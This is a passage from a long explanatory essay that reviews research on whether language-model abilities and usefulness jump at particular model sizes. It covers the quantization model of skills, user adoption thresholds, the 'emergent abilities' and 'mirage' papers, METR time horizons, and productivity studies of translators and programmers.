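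The case α = 1 shows how the jumps disappear. The most common quantum then accounts for 61 per cent of tokens, the tenth for 0.6 per cent and the hundredth for 0.006 per cent. After a model has learned ten quanta, 5.8 per cent of tokens still need one it lacks. After 100 quanta the figure is 0.6 per cent, and after 1,000 it is 0.06 per cent. Nobody would notice the arrival of the hundredth quantum in the average loss, but someone whose work depended on it would find the model useless before and usable after. (For real language models α is nearer 0.08, so the loss falls much more slowly.)

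Michaud and colleagues first tested whether this can happen in a network. They created 500 puzzles. In each one, the network had to tell whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law, with some appearing much more often than others. As the networks grew, they went from failing to solving each puzzle around a particular size, while the average loss over all puzzles followed a power law. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language works this way, because the researchers built separate skills and power-law frequencies into the data.

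The evidence from language models is more mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most it fell over several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on many quanta, but it fits gradual learning without quanta equally well. Even the abrupt drops could be noise, because each model size had only one training run.

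Michaud and colleagues also tried to find quanta directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters mattered for predicting them. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The method was uncertain by at least 0.2, so the agreement is weak. They thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. The theory also treats parameters only as storage, whereas larger models learn more from the same amount of text.

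*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the quantization model predicts fairly well how loss falls with size but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another. This model matches published scaling laws better in this respect. Both models treat skills as separate, so they differ more in the pace of learning they predict than in whether they predict jumps.

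Even if quanta exist, an ability will jump only if it depends on a single quantum or on several that models learn at about the same size. If partial knowledge is useful, an ability that draws on many quanta from across the list will improve gradually. General usefulness draws on a wide range of skills, so it should be among the smoothest quantities. The exception is a job that requires all of its skills, because a model that can do nine tenths of it may be of little use until it learns the rest.

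### A threshold in the user

The value of nine tenths of a job depends on what the user does about the rest. Suppose a person needs time M to do a task and time A to instruct a model and check its answer, and the model succeeds with probability q. If the person keeps trying until an answer is good, the average number of attempts is 1/q, so using the model saves time when

$$\frac{A}{q} < M, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q > \frac{A}{M}.$$

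The condition is the same if the person tries once and does the task by hand after a failure. If a report takes 60 minutes to write by hand and 15 minutes to request and check, the model has to succeed more than a quarter of the time. With repeated attempts, the average time is 75 minutes at a success rate of 20 per cent and 50 minutes at 30 per cent, so a small improvement makes using the model faster than writing the report by hand.

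Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this reasoning in *GDPval* to estimate savings on real office work. They collected tasks from 44 occupations that took professionals seven hours on average. Experts needed over an hour to compare finished versions of a task. If checking takes one hour, trying a model first saves time on average when it succeeds more than one time in seven. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work 47.6 per cent of the time. At that rate, trying the model once, and doing the task yourself if it fails, would cut the average time from 7 hours to about 4.7. The real saving could be smaller, because the tasks came with complete instructions and an ordinary user has no professional's version to compare the answer with.

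A user who follows this rule starts using the model for every such task as soon as q passes the threshold, but the benefit grows from zero. In the GDPval example, a model that succeeds one time in seven saves no time, and one that succeeds one time in five saves 24 minutes. So adoption can jump while the model's value to the user rises smoothly.

The benefit can rise much faster when a job has several steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which a worker can let AI do several steps in a row and check only the last result. This saves checking time, but the AI has to get every step right, so the success probabilities multiply, as in $p^n$. One example has two steps, which take 6 and 8 units of time by hand. The AI's success rate is $x^{11}$ on the first step and $x$ on the second, where $x$ is its general quality, between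 0 and 1. Checking the second step takes 4 units.

Below a quality of 0.5, the worker does everything by hand in 14 units of time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI does the easy step, and the average time falls to 10.3. Above 0.92, it is faster to let the AI do both steps, and the average time falls to 4 as quality approaches 1. The last 0.08 of quality saves more time than all the improvement before it. The average time never jumps, but a small improvement in quality saves almost 30 times as much time just above 0.92 as just below it.

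The threshold also depends on how the work is organised. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two hard steps and two easy ones. An easy step takes 8 units by hand. The AI succeeds on it 70 per cent of the time, and checking its work takes 6 units. Using the AI on one easy step therefore takes 6/0.7, or 8.6 units, so the worker is better off without it. If the two easy steps come one after the other, the AI can do both with a single check, which takes 6/0.49, or 12.2 units, compared with 16 by hand. The same model therefore helps a firm that does the easy steps together but not one that alternates easy and hard steps. Data on business processes are consistent with this. Steps done by AI tend to occur in unbroken runs, and a given type of step is more often done by AI when its neighbours are too.

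Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, too, a product's quality depends on the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which changes whether automating them is worthwhile. A firm may therefore have to automate several tasks together or none, even if the machines improve smoothly. Like Demirer and colleagues, Gans and Goldfarb give reasons to expect sudden changes inside a firm. Across an economy, firms would reach their thresholds at different times, so total use would rise more gradually unless many thresholds were close together.

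### A straight line that looks like a jump

Some sudden rises come mostly from how the graph is drawn. Suppose an ability grows in direct proportion to parameter count and reaches a score of 70 per cent at 175 billion parameters. The eight GPT-3 models would score 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1.1, 2.7, 5.2 and 70 per cent. Plotted against parameter count on an ordinary axis, these scores form a straight line. On the usual logarithmic axis, they stay near zero for seven models and then jump, much like the "phase changes" that the commenter on the GPT-3 paper described.

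Graphs of BIG-Bench results usually have a logarithmic size axis too. A participant in an online discussion of these graphs pointed out that the apparent leaps require many more parameters. In the imaginary example, a model must be 13 times as large to go from 5 to 70 per cent. Every additional billion parameters adds the same 0.4 points, so the leap is not evidence of a critical size. The choice of score can create a similar effect, and researchers have tested this by rescoring the same answers.

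### Why none of this gives a size in advance

Only two of these explanations contain a true discontinuity. The quantization model assumes that a skill is either present or absent, though a real network might acquire it quickly but continuously. In the adoption model, a user either hands over a task or does not. Each jump affects only one skill or one task. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* objects to the term "phase change" partly for this reason, since a physical phase change should occur uniformly throughout a material. The formula $p^n$ gives a curve that is steep in places but continuous, and a logarithmic axis changes only how a curve looks.

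These explanations also can't be used to forecast how many parameters a useful model needs. With the quantization model, one could in principle estimate how often a skill helps to predict the training text, use that frequency to work out the skill's place on the list of quanta, and multiply by C, the number of parameters needed per quantum. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting abilities from such frequencies, but nobody has a complete list of quanta or a reliable value for C.

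For tasks with many steps, the model size needed depends heavily on numbers that are hard to know. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters makes a mistake on 5 per cent of steps, and a user needs 80 per cent success on a 50-step task. The error rate has to fall to 0.45 per cent. If it falls with the square root of model size, this takes about 126 billion parameters. If it falls with the fourth root, it takes about 16 trillion. If checking becomes easy enough for the user to accept 50 per cent success, then without any change in the model, the first figure drops to 13 billion.

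Better training also moves the threshold, as reasoning did in the running-sum experiment. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, suspects that models much smaller than today's leading ones could do the tasks people actually want done. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a correct estimate of the computation needed for some task would be almost three times too high a year later.

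## Do measured abilities jump as models grow?

The GPT-3 graphs cover one family of models, with a wide gap in size between the two largest. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues used results from earlier papers to look for sudden rises in scores across several families. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They wrote that such a change is "also known as a phase transition".

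Some of the abilities on their list, with the scale at which each appeared:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU exam questions (average of 57 topics) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
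| MMLU (26 topics) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (30 topics) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

DeepMind's Chinchilla beat chance on many MMLU topics with a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, another DeepMind model. Both took about the same amount of computation to train, so Chinchilla must have been trained on about four times as much text. Wei and colleagues did not claim that any ability requires a particular size. They listed 14 tasks from BIG-Bench on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. They suggested better training text as one reason.

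Their strongest evidence that size matters comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when given one example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was unsuited to the task. But PaLM had much the same design, and its accuracy rose clearly above chance between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, though both models were trained on similar amounts of text. So the commenter who argued in 2020 that a flat curve might still rise at larger sizes was right about at least one task. We can't tell whether the rise was abrupt, because 540 billion is almost nine times 62 billion and there was no model in between.

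### Rescoring the same answers

Wei and colleagues knew that some jumps might come from how the tasks were scored. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. They thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose between options.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) tested the idea in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and scored the same answers in two ways. Exact match gives a point only if the whole answer is right. Token edit distance counts the tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. If the right answer is 9120 and the model writes 9130, exact match gives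 zero points, but the edit distance is only one if each digit is a token.

With exact match, scores on the longer answers stayed near zero and then rose sharply. With edit distance, they improved steadily. This is the expected pattern if accuracy per digit improves smoothly, because exact match gives credit only when every digit is right. Schaeffer and colleagues also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model got some sums exactly right. These successes had not shown up in smaller tests because a model that is right once in 500 attempts will usually score zero out of 100.

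Four models are weak evidence that a curve is smooth, particularly because the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. The experiment shows that small models already had some of the ability, which refutes the claim that they had none. It provides much less evidence about how fast the ability grew between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. Over 92 per cent of the abilities Wei had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That share could be high because many tasks use those scores. Better evidence comes from LaMDA, a Google family whose outputs were public. On tasks where its multiple-choice accuracy jumped, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.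 Chance may also have produced some of the jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 scores and 10 model families. That makes roughly 90,000 combinations (the paper's figure is a million), enough that some will look abrupt by chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. In networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly in larger networks. Networks that classified handwritten characters also showed a jump when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several in a row correctly. So the choice of score can produce a jump by itself, though this does not prove that it produced every jump in language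 models.

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", but the paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages and allows that language models may have such abilities. It also acknowledges that the best metric depends on what people want. Someone who needs a sum has little use for an answer with three of its four digits right. For that person, the sudden rise in exact match is real, even though the steady improvement in edit distance explains it.

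### Why multiple-choice scores are erratic

Later work by some of the same researchers makes the Brier result look less general. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on individual questions from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks tracked training compute across five families of models.

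One measure of a model's ability is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this measure had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. Dividing the probability by the total for all the listed options reduced the share of questions with a correlation that high to about 40 per cent. Converting the result to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

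Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if each wrong option gets 0.2, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.6. A forecaster therefore has to know how the probability of every wrong option will change as models grow. At a given probability for the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. The Brier score, which is gradual, also depends on the wrong options, and using it did not make scores predictable. So a gradual score removes the artificial step between wrong and right, but it may still change erratically as models grow.

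### A threshold in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, asked whether scores should be plotted against model size. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and varied the number of tokens from 33 billion to 3 trillion. When they plotted scores on twelve benchmarks against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer scored about as well as a larger model with the same loss.

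On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, a set of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, models of every size scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then their scores rose gradually rather than jumping.

The models with 6 billion parameters show why the threshold depends on loss rather than size. Those trained on 500 billion tokens or fewer stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks, while the one trained on 3 trillion tokens reached a loss below 2.2 nats and scored above chance.

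A threshold in loss still looks like a threshold in size if every model in a family trains on the same amount of text. Du and colleagues write the loss in that case as

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the lowest loss that any size could reach on that much text, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If an ability appears at a loss of $\eta$, it appears at a size of

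$$N^* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

Because α is small, a slight change in η makes a large difference to N*. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, a model needs 2.7 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2 nats and 5.1 billion to reach 2.1 nats. These figures are only an illustration, because Kaplan's group and Du's group measured loss on different text. More or better training text also lets a smaller model reach the threshold. Du and colleagues give the example of Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which did better than GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute.

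They also checked whether the scoring caused the bend. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option, like accuracy, stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but this did not mean that the models had learned any answers. A model that always gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75, while one that is confident and usually wrong has a higher, worse score. Above 2.2 nats, the models' scores were only improving toward 0.75.

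This is the best evidence that some thresholds are more than an effect of scoring, but it covers only the two exam benchmarks. Du and colleagues did not rescore GSM8K, whose problems take several steps, so compounding errors could explain the flat part of its curve. Even on the exams, the models may have been learning to answer multiple-choice questions rather than acquiring knowledge. The 2.2-nat figure also holds only for the text and tokens that Du and colleagues used.

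### Luck in training

Most graphs of ability against size use a single training run for each model. But training starts from random parameter values and usually goes through the text in random order, so two runs with the same design and data produce different models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists differences between runs as one of the discontinuities that remain when abilities are measured with gradual scores.

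Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers, 200 at each size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly could not. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score based on loss.

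Suppose, for example, that a training run has a 20 per cent chance of learning a skill at one size, 50 per cent at the next and 80 per cent at the one after. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64 per cent chance of seeing failure below some size and success from that size up, and the jump is as likely to come at the second size as at the third. Another laboratory could repeat the experiment and find a different "critical size", although the chance of learning the skill rises by the same 30 percentage points at each step.

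To avoid the cost of training from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models, reset their last layers to random values and trained them again on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the model with 500 million parameters scored near zero in some runs and at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing, in others. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored at least 25 per cent in every run. The low-scoring runs had failed to learn the answer format, so the split mainly reflected whether the model gave valid answers at all. Because both models had already been trained on a huge amount of text, the experiment may not show how often complete training runs would split this way.

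In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten complete training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the prompt repeated a sequence of numbers and the model had to supply the next one. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right number stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

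The researchers traced this to attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens it uses. To continue a repeated sequence, the model has to find the previous occurrence of the current number and copy what came after it. Before the jump, the relevant parts of the network spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, they focused on the right places. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the later attention patterns into the earlier model, it recovered most of the missing performance. This is strong evidence that attention limited the model on these tasks. However, the tasks were very simple, and the largest model was over 400 times smaller than GPT-3.

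### Is any of this a phase transition?

Several of these experiments found abrupt changes, but few found that ability jumps as models get larger. In the Pythia runs and the 2025 study of a small transformer's output, the abrupt change happened while a single model was training. The change came sooner and more reliably in larger Pythia models. If developers stop training at a fixed point, larger models could therefore succeed where smaller ones fail, even though some of the smaller ones might have succeeded with longer training.

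The addition experiment comes closer. Successful runs appeared suddenly when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads in each layer (a head is a unit that computes one attention pattern). Single-layer networks never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. This looks like a real minimum size for one skill, but most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, and the networks were tiny and trained only on addition. Looking for such a minimum at the scale of GPT-3 would be extremely expensive, because researchers would have to train many models at each of several sizes.

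### Can anyone predict the rise?

If abilities appear without warning, forecasts based on weaker models should fail. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested this with results from 36 model sizes across 11 designs, spanning a 100,000-fold range of compute. It fitted S-shaped curves to the weaker models' scores and used them to predict the stronger models' scores. For average scores on large benchmarks, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average. Individual tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10 per cent, but a few, especially multiple-choice tasks, had much larger ones.

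The forecasts worked only if the weaker models had already made some progress. While every score is at chance, you can't tell from the scores whether they will rise after one more doubling or stay flat for ten. So the method works well for averages across tasks, because some of the tasks are always improving, and is least useful for an ability that no model has yet shown.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families into three measures of general ability. They plotted scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, with these measures instead of compute on the horizontal axis. With so many models, the apparent jumps became smooth S-curves. Curves fitted to weak models, some only slightly better than chance, also predicted the stronger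 ones fairly well, with a typical error of 6 to 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 for predictions from training compute. The researchers registered their forecasts in advance, and these held up for models released over the next few months.

A smooth curve can still be steep. According to the fitted curve for three-digit subtraction, a model family like Llama 2 would go from 10 to 90 per cent accuracy with about six times as much compute. Because the Llama 2 models all trained on the same amount of text, this means about six times as many parameters, or fewer than three doublings, which is close to a jump. The same rise in accuracy on the other three tasks (two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian) would take between six and just over seven doublings, which is hard to call a jump.

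The method predicts one ability from others, so a forecaster must first know or estimate how the future model will do on the standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues found that general ability rises steadily with compute within a model family, but different families get very different amounts of ability from the same compute, so their curves don't give a single parameter count.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how well a developer can expect a model with a given amount of pretraining compute to perform after later training. They used about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2 per cent of models exceed. At 10²⁴ operations, about three times as many as GPT-3 used, that score was 83 per cent on a test of following precise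 instructions and 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems.

An S-curve in the logarithm of compute described these limits well. For four of the six benchmarks, when a curve was fitted to one period, the share of the next period's models that fell below it was within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. But across all six benchmarks the S-curve was off by 2.2 points on average, only modestly better than the 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. More flexible curves, including one made of separate steps, predicted new models no better, so there was no sign that the S-curve had smoothed over a jump common to the models. However, a limit drawn through the best of thousands of models could look smooth even if each family jumped at a different point.

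In mathematics, the limit kept rising as newer models scored above the old curve at the same pretraining compute. Models that had only been pretrained were well below the limit in mathematics and in following instructions, but close to it on a test of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues therefore found a fairly stable relationship between compute and score for knowledge. For mathematics, any compute threshold a forecaster read off the curve would soon have been too high.

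## Did language models become useful at a threshold, and was it a threshold in size?

Benchmark scores don't show how much of a person's work a model can do. Researchers have studied this more directly by measuring the length of the jobs AI agents can finish, giving workers models of different strengths, and counting what programmers produce. Their results, mostly from 2024 to 2026, show usefulness rising quickly, and perhaps abruptly in programming. Parameter count explains only part of the rise.

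### How long a job can an agent finish?

METR sums up an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each agent six times on more than a hundred software tasks, fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate at different task lengths, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

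| METR published | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | best recent models (new tasks) | about a working week |

The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). METR's earlier tasks gave no reliable measurements above 16 hours, so the researchers added longer and harder ones, which means the row is not strictly comparable with the others. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with around seven months in METR's original data from 2019 to 2025.

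Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. This growth has no special point at which agents become useful, but someone delegating one kind of job may still see a rapid change. Under Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate, an agent finishes the job 6 per cent of the time if its horizon is a quarter of the job's length, and 84 per cent of the time if its horizon is four times the job's length. Going from the first horizon to the second requires four doublings, which now take a little over 14 months.

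The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent, but a systematic error of plausible size in the human times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such errors are quite possible because, in January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

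The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with complete instructions and a computer can check the result. Naam, an author and investor, compared METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. By his figures, as Faisal reports, models reached 80 per cent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart gave lengths 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Staff at these companies probably give models unusually hard and vague work. METR's measurements may well be right for the tasks it uses, but a doubling on those tasks doesn't double what people can delegate.

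METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and had staff rate the designs. A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". Faisal writes that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". METR still found none of the designs good enough to use, so a year of clear improvement had not yet saved it any work on this task.

### Crashing waves or rising tides

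Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked whether AI takes over work in "crashing waves", where models abruptly go from failing to succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, or in a "rising tide", where they improve continuously on many tasks at once. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 ratings of models' work from people experienced in those jobs.

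The study found little evidence of "crashing waves", or abrupt jumps in what models can do. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models produced minimally sufficient work roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70 per cent of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If failures came at a constant rate per minute, the length of task that models complete half the time would have grown from about 2.0 to 2.9 hours. METR's time horizon for software tasks doubled about three times over the same period, according to the yearly rates in ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

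The difference is probably due in part to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration in AI mainly in programming and mathematics, where such checking is easy. The study by Mertens and colleagues is therefore good evidence that AI did not suddenly get better at ordinary written work, but weaker evidence about agents that write and run programs for hours.

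Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks to do with one of 13 language models or without one. For every tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model, the translators worked 12.3 per cent faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations and they earned 16.1 per cent more per minute. Each doubling of computation therefore made them less than four per cent faster. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

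This looks nothing like a phase transition, but translation tolerates errors better than some other tasks. A translator can still save time by starting from a draft with a few errors, whereas that many may stop a program from running. An average rate across 13 models could also hide a sudden jump between two of them. And the experiment related productivity to training computation, which depends on the amount of text as well as the parameter count.

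### More code, few more releases

Programming is the most likely place for a sudden rise in usefulness. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They counted commits, which are saved changes to a program. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent. The largest increase came with interactive agents, which brought a new kind of tool as well as a stronger model, so it can't be attributed to model size.

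Much less of the extra code reached users. According to MIT Sloan, developers started 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases. For the latest tools, Quartz (2026) reports 741 per cent more lines of code but 20 per cent more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang blame human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see how strong this effect is, suppose the two kinds of effort matter equally. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

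$$\text{output} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where A is the work done with AI and H is the work that people still do themselves, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8, the 180 per cent increase in commits, and H stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. Even with unlimited A it would rise by only 26 per cent. A model could therefore improve very suddenly at writing code while the supply of finished software hardly changed, until firms also found a faster way to do the rest.

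### Did coding agents cross a threshold in late 2025?

Some programmers say language models suddenly became more useful in the last weeks of 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in January 2026 that he had gone from producing about 80 per cent of his code by hand and with autocomplete in November to leaving about 80 per cent to agents in December.

METR came across similar behaviour while trying to measure how much AI speeds developers up. In February 2026 it reported that many more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than before, but it no longer trusted its own estimate, since the developers who gained most may have been the ones who declined. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which could have put off others.

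METR's time horizons are also consistent with rapid improvement. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP interview with a METR researcher, uses Claude Opus 4.5 as its example, with a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. But the upper end of METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, so much of the difference could be noise.

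Karpathy could have changed his habits without a sudden improvement in the model, because a user may switch to an agent as soon as it saves slightly more time than it takes to use. Many programmers with similar work and the same agents would switch at about the same time.

There may also have been a real acceleration, but probably not because of size. In November 2026 nostalgebraist, the blogger who had doubted the jumps in the GPT-3 graphs, looked at the capability index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not show a similar change until late 2025. He suggested that each company had sped up once, and for the same reason. If so, the threshold that programmers noticed came largely from reinforcement learning.

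### More useful without being larger

By 2022 there was good evidence that a model could become more useful without becoming larger. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI further trained GPT-3 models to do what users asked. The models first learned to imitate good answers that people had written to sample requests. People then ranked the models' own answers, and a second network learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language models to produce answers that this network rated highly. For the largest model, this further training took less than 2 per cent of the computation used in pretraining.

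Raters preferred the answers of the resulting model, a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The new model was more useful to the people giving it instructions, though it was about 135 times smaller. It did not necessarily know more or reason better, since raters can prefer a model's answers because it attempts the right task. But many people would not have noticed whether a model was unable to do what they wanted or was able to but did something else.

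After GPT-4, the leading models themselves got smaller. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-3. He estimated that GPT-4o, released the following year, had around 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. (These are total counts. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token.)

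The companies had not published these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil calculated how small a version of GPT-4 would have to be to run that fast at that price on the chips of the time. He warned that his result for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two, but even 400 billion parameters would be less than a quarter of GPT-4's size.

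Models with published sizes are better evidence. Meta's Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as GPT-3, yet it beat the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks. So passing a fixed minimum size somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-4 cannot be what made GPT-4 so much more useful.

Most of Erdil's explanations concern the cost of running a model. Once millions of people were using these systems, training a smaller model on more text became worthwhile because it saved computation on every answer. Researchers had also revised their estimate of how much text a model of a given size should be trained on. Reasoning made speed more valuable, because a model may write ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees.

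Cost also limits how useful a very large model can be. Erdil thought existing hardware could run a model with 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens per second for about $3,000 per million tokens. That is $108 to $216 an hour, close to the cost of hiring a person. At that price, the model might not be worth using for most jobs even if it were much more capable than its predecessors.

### GPT-4.5 and longer reasoning

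Erdil did not expect the shrinking to last, and gave an 80 per cent chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest model. The company said that the model had broader knowledge, conversed more naturally and made up facts less often. But *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it "won't crush benchmarks".

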